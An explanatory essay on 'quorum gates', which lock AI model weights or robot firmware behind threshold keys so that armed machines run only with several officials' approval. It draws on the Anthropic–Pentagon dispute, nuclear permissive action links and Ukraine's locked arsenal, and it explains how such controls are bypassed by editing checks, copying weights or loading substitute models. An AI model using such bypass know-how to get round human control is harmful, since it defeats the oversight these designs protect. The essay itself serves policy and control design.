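# Threshold keys as a check on automated force: locking AI weights and firmware behind several key holders

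## What is a quorum gate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A quorum gate is a design in which an AI model, or the device that runs it, works only after several people jointly release a cryptographic key or signature. For example, five people might each hold a piece of the key, and any three could use it together. The idea applies mainly to armed robots and drones. Someone who controls gated machines, lawfully or not, cannot use them alone, because they do not work without the group's approval. The closest precedent is the permissive action link, the coded lock on US nuclear weapons.

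People who order the use of force have always needed other people to carry it out, and soldiers and police officers can refuse, stall or go home. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal is an unreliable check, since many troops have fired on crowds when ordered to, but anyone planning a coup has to allow for it. Replacing the troops with machines removes this check. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worried that a large army of drones or robots could operate with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot.

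That may be part of the appeal for some rulers. Hiebert (2026) reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of procurement requests from China's military, and that they suggest its push to automate stems partly from political leaders' distrust of their own officers. The problem extends beyond armies, since Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), expects police forces to use weapons that pick their own targets from sensor data.

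### Why a rule or a contract is not enough

The obvious remedy is to forbid the dangerous uses, either by regulation or in the software supplier's contract. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 showed how far a contractual ban can be relied on.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military work allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current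 models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved, and that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment that professional troops do. He did not oppose these weapons permanently, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defense.

The Pentagon saw an outsider claiming a say over military operations. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and gave the company three days to comply. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a legal label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

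The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and could not directly see how the military used the model. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. Hiebert cites press accounts that American forces were relying on Claude for operations in Iran within hours of the blacklisting. This did not violate any order, because the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase out the software, but it shows that the software kept working regardless of relations between supplier and user.

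Rules that a government writes for itself have a different weakness, which is that the government can change them. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the Pentagon's standing policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not prohibit them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed that requirement. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* relays a Pentagon official's contrary statement that the department's regulations already kept human judgment in the chain, so Anthropic's clause was superfluous. Even if the official was right about the rule as it stood, Anthropic would have been relying on the Pentagon to leave it in place.

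The courts have so far split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August 2026 the district court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It found nothing in the record to explain how the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, as the Pentagon had alleged. A month later a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly." On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.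 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

The judges' worry applies to quorum gates because a working gate would give its key holders roughly the power that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. Under Secretary Emil Michael objected even to a much weaker arrangement, complaining that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to phone them in real time for an exception to their limits. A government that objects to phoning a supplier for permission is unlikely to give that supplier a key, so the plausible key holders are public officials, perhaps from different branches of the state. Whether a government would bind itself even to them is a political question that cryptography does not settle.

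### Weights, firmware and keys

A quorum gate can lock either a model's weights or a device's firmware. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They are stored in a file, and a fairly simple program combines them with an input, such as a camera image, to compute an output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. It starts the device and controls parts such as the motors, radio and trigger mechanism, so a robot cannot move unless its firmware works.

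Encryption turns a file into apparent noise, and only the right key can recover the file. Symmetric encryption is fast and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A typical key is a random string of 256 bits, which has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody can find it by guessing. But it is hard to get the key to the right people without anyone else seeing it. Public-key encryption makes this easier by using a matched pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and use it to encrypt, but only the private key can decrypt.

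Public-key methods are slow on large files, so engineers encrypt the file with a symmetric key, called the data key here, and then encrypt the data key with the public key. To control several gigabytes of weights, someone then only has to control the 32-byte data key and the private key that decrypts it.

A digital signature also uses a key pair. The owner of the private key computes a signature for a particular file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner signed the file and that it has not changed since. A signed file remains readable and copyable unless someone also encrypts it.

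A single person could hold the private key used for decryption and signing. Under k-of-n approval, n people hold shares of the key instead. Any k of them can decrypt or sign together, and fewer than k cannot do either. If approval takes three of five holders, two can be ill, dead or unwilling without stopping the others, but three who refuse can block a request.

### Approval that the machine cannot do without

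Many systems already require approval before they act, but most of these requirements would not stop a determined owner. Suppose a robot's control program contains a line to the effect of "if three officials have approved, begin the patrol." Even if the officials have excellent cryptographic keys and the program checks their approvals without error, a technician who can edit the program can delete the condition and start the patrol. This works because the robot already contains everything it needs to patrol without the officials' keys.

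Now suppose that the robot's weights are encrypted and that the officials' approval produces the data key. Without that approval, the robot has no model to run, whatever lines of code the technician deletes. An approval step of this second kind is load-bearing, like a wall that holds up a house, because it supplies something the machine needs in order to run. One can test whether an approval step is load-bearing by imagining that a skilled and hostile owner removes it, and asking whether the machine would still work.

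Anthropic's contract terms were not load-bearing by that test, and neither was the proposed phone call, because the military already had a working model. OpenAI's agreement came closer, because the company keeps its models in data centers and off "edge devices," meaning hardware in the field such as the drone itself. A weapon that depended on one of these models would lose access to it when the connection failed. But as Transformer notes, a drone can make split-second judgments with a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer and leave the rest to the cloud, so a large model can help it kill without being aboard. OpenAI alone also controls access to the models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told his staff that they do not get to make operational decisions about the Pentagon's use.

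Signatures can also make the key holders' approval necessary, though less securely. If a chip refuses to start unsigned firmware, the firmware can't run without a signature as long as nobody can alter or replace the chip. Decryption is generally stronger because it supplies missing content, whereas a signature only permits the use of software that is already there in full.

### Ten thousand patrol robots

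In a hypothetical example, an interior ministry owns 10,000 armed patrol robots that all run the same AI model. The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The ministry's engineers store each parameter in 4 bits, so the file is 32 billion bits, or about 4 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training, it would be four times as large. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits makes the model somewhat less accurate but small enough to fit on a robot's onboard computer.

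Five people from different institutions, such as the ministry, the courts and the parliament, hold shares of the private key, and three must agree to use it. In the simplest version, every robot carries the same encrypted file of weights. When the ministry wants to deploy the robots, it sends the holders a request. Each holder who consents contributes a result computed from their share, and three results unlock the data key. The robots receive this key, decrypt the weights into working memory and start. With only two results, the 4-gigabyte file on each robot's drive stays unreadable.

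A quorum gate restores only part of the check that is lost when robots replace human officers. A minister with 10,000 officers needs a large share of them to cooperate, and they decide on the street, looking at the people they are supposed to shoot. If he uses robots instead, he needs approval from three signatories, who decide beforehand from a written request and may never see what follows. Without the gate, though, he might need only a few technicians.

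For the gate to do even this much, four things must hold.

1. No one place holds the whole key. If the contractor that generated the private key kept a copy, or if the holders send their shares to one server that puts them together, then whoever controls the contractor or the server can do without the holders.

2. No usable copy of the model exists outside the lock. Four gigabytes fit easily on a memory card and cross a one-gigabit network link in about half a minute. Since all the robots run the same model, a single readable copy, left over from training or taken from one unlocked robot, would serve for the other 9,999.

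3. The machines cannot run without the key. Encrypting the weights protects only those weights. An engineer who can install new firmware might load some other model of similar size, and anyone can download such models from the internet. The substitute might patrol badly, but a ministry planning to clear a square may not need it to patrol well. The gate therefore has to cover the hardware's willingness to accept other software, as well as the original file.

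4. The holders can really refuse. They need to know what they are approving, and they need to be able to say no without losing their posts to someone more agreeable. Anthropic's refusal concerned a contract rather than a key, but it gives some idea of the price: the company says that the designation that followed cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A judge who holds one share of five has no such resources, and the minister who wants her consent may also have a hand in choosing her successor.

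## What did permissive action links achieve?

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon or its launch system. Without the right code, nobody can arm the weapon in the normal way. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s because it had stationed many weapons with its allies and could not be sure who would control them in a crisis. With the locks, it could leave the weapons in place and still decide whether anyone used them.

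There is no publicly known case of anyone arming an American nuclear weapon without permission, or of a PAL stopping someone who tried. The evidence therefore comes mainly from how the military installed and ran PALs, and from one real test of the same idea, involving Soviet locks in Ukraine.

### From a sentry to a switch

Late in 1960 a team from the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases where allied pilots were prepared to drop American bombs. US law required the weapons to stay under American control. On one runway, in Germany or Turkey (accounts are hazy), the team saw an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off at the first warning. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked a sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot took off without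 authority, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

In January 1961 Los Alamos sent Washington a memo by Agnew that described a better arrangement. The weapon would get a new connector that the crew could reach, for example near an access door, and a cable would join it to a small new decoder deep inside. A switch in the decoder would leave a gap in the arming circuits until someone sent the right code through the cable. Until the switch closed that gap, the weapon could not charge the capacitors that fire its detonators. To get around the decoder, a thief would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together.

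Sandia, the laboratory that engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, showed Congress a prototype that spring. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the arrival of these "prescribed action links" to 1960. Another account gives the original name as "proscribed action link." Officers reportedly disliked "proscribed" because it means forbidden, and "permissive" replaced it.

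The armed services resisted the locks themselves as well as the name. Commanders feared losing their independence, and being left with useless weapons in a war if a lock broke or a code was missing. They eventually accepted the locks because they made it safer to spread weapons out. Weapons that depend on guards are easiest to control in a few well-defended places, but a Soviet attack could destroy or capture them there. With PALs, the army could scatter its weapons across Europe in a crisis without giving up control of them.

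In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered permissive action links for US nuclear weapons in Europe. The order did not cover weapons based elsewhere, including Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles in the United States. Yet the head of that command, General Thomas Power, worried some of his subordinates. One of them, General Horace Wade, later recalled fearing that Power was unstable and could launch the force himself under certain conditions.

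Accounts disagree about when the military finished installing PALs. A common account puts it in September 1962, at a cost of $23 million. That cannot be true of every weapon, because the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis that October. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The chronology in Stevens also suggests a longer effort, with advanced work on controlling the use of weapons from 1962 to 1965.

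The gaps lasted much longer than that. In 1974 two NATO members, evidently Greece and Turkey, fought each other. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then learned that many American tactical (battlefield) weapons had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of them. Equipping the remaining tactical weapons took two more years. But in 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still had only mechanical combination locks, and the last of these locks seem to have stayed in use until about 1987.

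The completion dates of 1976 and 1987 are compatible if 1976 refers to any lock with a combination and 1987 refers only to coded switches. By the stricter definition, the United States took about 25 years to carry out Kennedy's order, although the technology had existed for most of that time.

### Longer codes and fewer guesses

Engineers sorted PALs into lettered categories, which public lists give as A to F without an E.

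| Lock | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocked a circuit, a cavity or access to the controls. In some versions two people each knew half of the combination. |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missile warheads. Crews plugged in a portable unit to enter the code. |
| Category B | 4 digits | Used on bombs, with entry from the cockpit. Staff could check the code, change it or relock the weapon. Later models limited wrong tries. |
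| Category C | 6 digits | Limited wrong tries. Possibly just a late version of Category B. |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several different codes, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon. |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a much longer code. |

The limit on wrong tries probably mattered more than the extra digits. A thief who can enter one code every ten seconds will get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours, and all million six-digit codes in less than four months. If the lock allows only ten wrong codes, his chance of opening a six-digit lock is one in 100,000, however long he has. On Category D and F weapons, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

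This is also why a code long enough for a bomb is too short for an encrypted file of AI weights. A thief who copies the file can test guesses on his own computers, with no limit on the number of tries. At a billion guesses a second, he would try every 12-digit code in about 17 minutes. The data key in a quorum gate therefore needs its 256 bits.

Category D locks accepted several codes so that commanders could choose which weapons to unlock. According to one declassified list, each lock accepted six unlock codes, and any one of them was enough to arm the weapon, so the extra codes did not require more people to agree. Headquarters could give different groups of weapons different combinations of codes and then unlock a chosen group with a single message.

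The older mechanical locks came closer to shared control when two people each knew half of the combination. But this was a crude way to divide a secret, because someone who knows two digits out of four has only 100 possibilities left to try. A proper share of a key doesn't make the key any easier to guess.

### The unlock code and the order to fire

A PAL code makes a weapon usable but is not an order to use it. The order is a separate message from the president or a lawful successor, with its own code to prove that it is genuine. In 1976 Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress that this proof accompanies the order down the chain of command, almost to the weapon itself.

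The codes the president carries belong to the second system. They identify him to the military and do not unlock any weapon. Jimmy Carter's codes once went to the dry cleaners in his clothes, and the FBI took Ronald Reagan's away with his clothing after he was shot in 1981. Nobody could have armed a bomb with either set of codes.

The military holds the unlock codes and distributes them fairly widely, though not to the officers in charge of individual weapons. Some air bases have kept PAL codes on hand, apparently in encrypted form, and staff must destroy these among the first things in an emergency. Planners had to weigh the danger of too many copies against the danger that an enemy strike would kill everyone who had one, an early case of the always/never dilemma. Declassified documents confirm that presidents have also delegated some authority to order nuclear use, but the extent of that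 delegation is still secret.

The arrangements differ by weapon. When B-1 bombers were on nuclear alert, ground staff unlocked the PALs before takeoff, and a separate coded switch kept the crew from releasing the bombs until an authorization arrived. Missile submarines long had no PALs, because thieves and foreign troops could hardly reach their weapons and radio contact with a submerged boat is slow and unreliable. The Navy relied on a launch procedure that needed much of the crew, and did not add a coded control until about 1997.

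Nobody in this system has the job of judging whether the president's order is wise. Crews check that the order is authentic. Officers who hold the unlock codes could refuse to pass them on, but that would be disobedience, and the president could replace them. The lock doesn't restrain those officers either, because it accepts a correct code whether or not anyone has authorized its use.

### Eight zeros

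Even a well-made lock does little good if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, said this was the situation at American missile silos. Launching a Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile, was supposed to require an eight-digit unlock code. By Blair's account, Strategic Air Command feared that the codes would not reach its crews in time, so it set them all to 00000000. He said the crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklist, and that this continued until 1977.

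The Air Force has denied Blair's account. In a statement to the House Armed Services Committee that came to light in 2014, it said that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM," meaning a Minuteman missile. Taken literally, this denies only that anyone used the zeros to unlock a missile for launch. Blair had not claimed that anyone did, and the United States has never launched a Minuteman in war.

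Blair's account is hard to dismiss because it is specific and he had worked with the checklists, but it is still largely one man's testimony. The date of 1976 or 1977 that historians sometimes give for new controls on strategic missiles and bombers also comes from him, so it is not independent support.

If Blair was right, the lock on the missiles would not have stopped an insider. The fault lay not with the engineers but with the organization that chose the codes, which cared more about being able to launch than about preventing an unauthorized launch. The key holders of a quorum gate would face a similar temptation. If they tire of being called at night, they can leave all their shares with one duty officer, who could then open the gate alone even though the cryptography still works.

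### Ukraine's locked arsenal

A lock on a nuclear weapon normally has to hold for hours or days, until loyal troops recover the weapon, but in Ukraine the locks had to hold for years against a state with its own missile designers.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) lists 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) gives a figure of about 670 bomber weapons, which together with the missile warheads makes roughly 1,900 strategic warheads. Ukraine also had more than 2,500 tactical weapons, which Russia had removed by mid-1992.

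The strategic weapons had Soviet locks, not American PALs. The United States had offered the Soviet Union its PAL technology in 1971, but Moscow had shown no interest. It relied heavily on officers watching other officers, and little is public about its technical locks. But the principle was the same as with PALs, since Russia held the codes for the weapons in Ukraine's possession. The missiles' command lines ran directly to Moscow through long underground cables.

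Russia's physical hold on the arsenal in Ukraine weakened quickly. Many of the missile troops swore loyalty to Ukraine, and by mid-1993 the guards at the central warhead stores had done the same. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* mentions reports that Ukraine was trying to gain access to the control systems. Yevgeny Maslin, the Russian general in charge of nuclear munitions, reportedly said that his country had in effect lost control of the weapons there. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile, *Ukraine*, says that Ukraine never had operational control. Both can be right, because Russia could no longer be sure of guarding or recovering the warheads, and Ukraine could not fire them.

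Published estimates of how long the locks would have held range from a few months to a year and a half, partly because the estimates refer to different tasks.

The estimate that Ukraine would need six months to a year to decipher the codes comes from senior Russian officers whom TIME cited without naming. They thought Ukraine was most interested in its air-launched cruise missiles and bombs. These officers presumably knew the locks better than any outsider did. But Russia wanted other countries to press Ukraine to disarm, so the officers also had a reason to make the danger sound close.

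In the summer of 1993, Blair thought Ukraine might quickly bypass the locks on the long-range missiles if it seized the missiles intact. The one big task left would be to program new targets into their computers. He estimated that everything would take "several months" if Russia did not intervene. Other estimates, from late 1993, were that Ukraine would break the codes between December 1993 and March 1994.

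The estimate of 12 to 18 months comes from Mariana Budjeryn, a Ukrainian historian at Harvard, and refers to full operational control, which involves more than opening a lock. Ukraine would have needed a force suited to its own purposes, but it had only part of another country's. In Giacomo's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), an interview, Budjeryn says that Ukraine could technically have taken control "with some effort." She adds that missiles with a range of 10,000 kilometers or more were poorly suited to threatening neighboring Russia. The bombers' weapons were more useful for that, but according to Blair, Russia was believed to have kept the codes and removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles. The missing parts would have delayed even someone who had broken the lock.

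All of these figures are guesses, because Ukraine never completed the attempt. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017) searched archives and interviewed participants for *Interpreting the Bomb*, and found little sign that Ukraine's leaders seriously wanted a nuclear deterrent. The leaders mostly wanted Russia and the West to recognize the weapons as Ukrainian property, so that Ukraine could demand compensation and security guarantees for giving them up.

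Ukraine faced other obstacles to keeping the warheads. It depended on Russia to maintain them, and keeping them would have cost it Western aid. The Belfer Center thinks Russia would at least have tried to sabotage a Ukrainian weapons program and might have used force. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed on terms for removing the weapons, and the last warheads left in May 1996.

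The locks therefore deserve only part of the credit. Because of them, Ukraine could not become a nuclear power overnight, and any attempt would probably have taken long enough for Russia and the United States to notice and respond. Diplomats used that time to reach a deal. The locks might have achieved much less if Ukraine had been determined to open them and nobody had been in a position to object. That limitation matters for armed robots, whose owner would usually be a government with years to work on the machines and no stronger neighbor demanding them back.

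### Central control and divided control

Ukraine also took part in a failed attempt to divide control of nuclear weapons among several governments. In December 1991 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the four new states with strategic weapons on their soil, agreed that their leaders would decide jointly on any nuclear strike. A special telephone system would connect the four leaders to Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded their joint forces.

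The power to launch, however, stayed with Shaposhnikov and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. Sinovets and Budjeryn describe an alleged secret decree that allowed Yeltsin to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. Their evidence is a remark that Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, made to the French foreign minister in January 1992. Even if the decree never existed, Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov could have launched without telephoning the other leaders. Those three leaders had a promise that Russia would ask them, but launching the missiles required nothing from them.

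Ukraine tried to change this by asking for a "blocking button," which would have let it stop launches from its territory. At a Defense Council meeting in April 1992, the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems confirmed that nobody could add such a button to the control system without Russia's agreement. A week later, Ukraine's parliament still called for developing "technical means" to prevent the weapons' use.

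A working button would have given Ukraine a real veto over the missiles on its soil. But if the missiles could launch whenever Ukraine failed to press the button in time, that veto would have been a weaker check than a quorum gate. A quorum gate keeps the machines off until enough key holders act, so a holder who is asleep or cut off has the same effect as one who refuses.

A PAL enforces central command, whereas a quorum gate is meant to divide it. The PAL's designers wanted to stop thieves, allied pilots and rogue officers from using nuclear weapons without the president's order. Robots will bring similarly serious dangers, such as a police unit that sells its machines or a hacker who takes them over. But the better a lock prevents unauthorized use, the more power it gives whoever controls the codes at the top.

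For that reason, governments have been wary of locks designed by others. After 2001 the United States considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan. American officials saw legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. The United States instead paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment and training to help protect Pakistan's arsenal.

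Central control can also pass to the wrong people, and locks that keep local commanders from acting without Moscow do not protect against that. During the failed coup of August 1991, whose plotters included the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was at his holiday house in Crimea. Three duty officers nearby held his "nuclear briefcase," which contained the codes for launching the arsenal. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*, generals who apparently sided with the plotters cut off both the house and the officers at 4:32 in the afternoon. Gorbachev regained the connection only after he returned to Moscow early on August 22.

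Suppose the interior ministry with 10,000 patrol robots copied the PAL exactly. Each robot would need a code, and the minister's office would hold it. A thief could not use a stolen robot, and a mutinous police chief could not turn a few hundred of them against the government. But the minister could send all 10,000 into the streets without asking anyone. To restrain him, the designers would have to keep the code requirement but ensure that no single person, including him, could supply the code.

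## When does bypassing a lock destroy what it guards?

A thief can defeat a lock by picking it or bypassing it. Picking means opening the lock as its owner would, with a copied key or a guessed code. A thief who bypasses the lock leaves it shut and reaches the contents another way, such as by climbing through a window. Longer codes and limits on wrong tries make picking harder but don't prevent bypassing.

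The launch lock on American Minuteman missiles had this weakness. Two officers had to turn two keys, several meters apart, within a few seconds of each other, so that nobody could launch alone. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that, from what he has read, every launch officer worked out how one person could turn both keys, which didn't require copying a key or learning a code.

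An integral lock is meant to close off this second route. Its designers build it so deeply into a device that removing it breaks the device.

### From a hidden switch to a self-disabling weapon

The first PALs were switches attached to a weapon's electrical circuits. Designers soon saw that a thief who could reach the wiring could bypass the switch, so they buried it deep in the weapon and disguised its shape and markings to hide its function from anyone without the manual. Disguise is a poor defense because manuals leak, and *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, cites the nineteenth-century maxim that a system's security must depend on its key and not on a secret design.

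Burying the switch made a bypass slow but not impossible. In 1961 engineers at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began trying to build a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its lock, rather than an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the perfected design went into weapons with Category D and F PALs. Some weapons also have a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon, and piercing it does irreparable damage.

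According to a 1987 assessment, a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. Outsiders cannot test that claim, and official language is more modest. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) defines use control as measures that ensure timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation." The same order calls for measures to help recover a stolen weapon in the meantime.

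The method also needs room inside the weapon. Atomic demolition munitions, which ground troops were to carry to the target, were too small and simple for designers to put a PAL out of reach, so the military stored them in containers that sensed tampering. This is weaker than an integral lock because the weapon can work without the container.

### Failing in the right order

Other parts of a nuclear weapon keep it from exploding in a fire or a crash. These parts have a different purpose from PALs, though people often confuse the two. They are much better documented in public sources than PALs are, and they show how engineers make one part fail before another.

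The United States had 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) explain in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that early designers relied partly on guesses about what would happen in an accident. They assumed, for example, that a fire would disable the weapon by melting soldered joints and breaking the circuits, but a fire can also char the insulation between two wires and connect them. Many early safety switches ran on an aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, which damaged wiring could easily deliver to the switch. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 25 switches of one early type that operated by mistake between 1961 and 1981, through equipment faults or human error.

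Accidents could also resemble real use. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell out and one's parachute opened, much as it would have over a target. In Indiana in 1964, a bomber carrying five weapons had an accident on an icy runway and caught fire. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not considered.

Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 then scattered radioactive material over wide areas. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the weapons laboratories, required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions and one in a million in any accident. Engineers at Sandia met these limits with a design based on three principles, which Wolfgang (2012) calls isolation, incompatibility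 and inoperability in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*.

Isolation means keeping stray energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. These parts sit in an exclusion region, a space inside a barrier that blocks electricity and other forms of energy. The barrier needs an opening because a complete barrier would also block the energy needed to use the weapon. The opening is closed by a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after it receives a particular signal. It keeps blocking energy through shocks, crashes and a good deal of fire.

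Incompatibility means choosing a signal that no accident is likely to imitate. Strong links respond to a unique signal, a fixed pattern that often has 24 steps, rather than to a plain voltage, which a fallen power line could supply. If each step can take two forms, about 16.8 million patterns are possible. Most strong links allow only one try, and a wrong step jams them. A weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. In a common arrangement, one pattern shows that a person has deliberately commanded the weapon's use, and the other shows that the weapon is moving as it would on its way to a target.

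The third principle, inoperability, is needed because a hot enough fire will defeat any barrier. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot explode without and that fails early. It is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, made from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares this to a race between a steel padlock and an ice cream bar to see which melts first. In Donnell's example, the capacitor fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the strong link holds until 1,100°F (about 590°C), so the weapon can no longer explode well before the fire opens the barrier.

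The weak link has to sit close to the strong link, or a fire on one side of the weapon might reach the strong link first. In the first generation of these parts, from the 1970s, the two were not always close enough.

### Why two strong links

Engineers assume that each strong link fails in at most one accident in a thousand. If two strong links fail independently, both fail in at most one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which is Walske's limit for accidents. Engineers count on a third safety device only under normal conditions, where it lowers the figure by another factor of a thousand, to one in a billion.

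A single switch that failed only once in a million accidents would meet the same limit, but nobody could show that it did. If a switch fails with probability 1/1,000, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is 0.999^*n*, which falls to one half at about 693 tests. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, estimates that even 50 percent confidence in one such switch requires roughly 700 tests without a failure, for just one set of conditions. A one-in-a-million switch would need about 693,000 tests, far more than the number of switches anyone would make. Even the one-in-a-thousand figure is partly a judgment. Brewer says the laboratories assert it on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert opinion.

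The multiplication also depends on there being no single cause that can make both links fail. If one accident in 10,000 produces a shock that opens both, the chance of a double failure is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times Walske's limit, however good each link is otherwise. Sandia therefore tries to use different mechanisms, materials and signals for the two links, and sometimes different design teams.

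It is harder to make people independent of one another. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realizing they carried live nuclear warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the mistake. If each check independently failed one time in ten, all five would fail together one time in 100,000. But the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal one, and people skipped checks or did them carelessly. Similarly, requiring three key holders to approve adds little protection over requiring one if two of them sign whatever the third has signed.

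### Fires and thieves

Strong links and weak links give little protection against an adversary. A fire is very unlikely to produce a 24-step pattern by chance, but a person who knows the pattern can send it, and the United States has usually left these patterns unclassified. A capacitor that melts at 300°F does not stop a thief either, because a thief would keep the weapon cool. The PAL and the tamper protection around it are meant to stop thieves.

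However, Livermore's tamper protection relies on the same order of events as the weak link. Something the weapon needs must fail before the barrier does, though the cause is a person's interference rather than heat.

As far as outsiders know, a weapon locked by a PAL contains everything it needs to explode, and its security lies in how hard it is to reach those parts without ruining them. The 1961 prototype was a switch that interrupted the arming circuits. Later models use cryptography in some way that remains secret. According to a popular theory, PALs go further and encrypt the precise timing of the weapon's firing sequence, with the unlock code as the key. A thief who cut out the lock would then have a bomb without the instructions for setting it off. This would be an ideal precedent for a quorum gate, but no public evidence confirms it.

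### Yes-or-no checks and missing information

Software is much easier to take apart than a warhead. *VirtSC* (2019) gives the example of a user who alters paid software to skip the check for a valid license key. A technician can delete the line that requires the officials' approval in the same way. Programmers can make this harder by adding code that checks the rest of the program for changes. But that code is software too, so a patient attacker can find and remove it.

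A signature check has the same weakness. Suppose three of the five key holders for the interior ministry's patrol robots jointly sign the weights file, which stays readable on each robot's drive. When a robot starts, a small program tests whether the signature matches the file. Even if the mathematics is unbreakable, the test yields only a yes or no, and the next instruction shuts the robot down if the answer is no.

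If a technician replaces that instruction with one that does nothing, the robot still performs the test but ignores the result and loads the weights. He does not have to forge a signature or steal anyone's share, and he can copy the edited program to the other 9,999 robots. To stop him, the designers would have to put the check in hardware that he cannot alter, which is the purpose of secure boot.

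For ordinary programs, *Methods of executable code protection* (2014) instead recommends encrypting the important parts so that only the right key restores them. If the ministry's engineers encrypt the robots' weights, the technician can still delete any test, but the robot will then load the encrypted file as if it were a model. Each of the 8 billion parameters will have one of 16 possible values more or less at random, so the output will be unrelated to the camera's images. The robot may twitch or stand still, but it cannot patrol. Editing the program cannot repair this, because nothing on the robot's drive reveals the missing data key.

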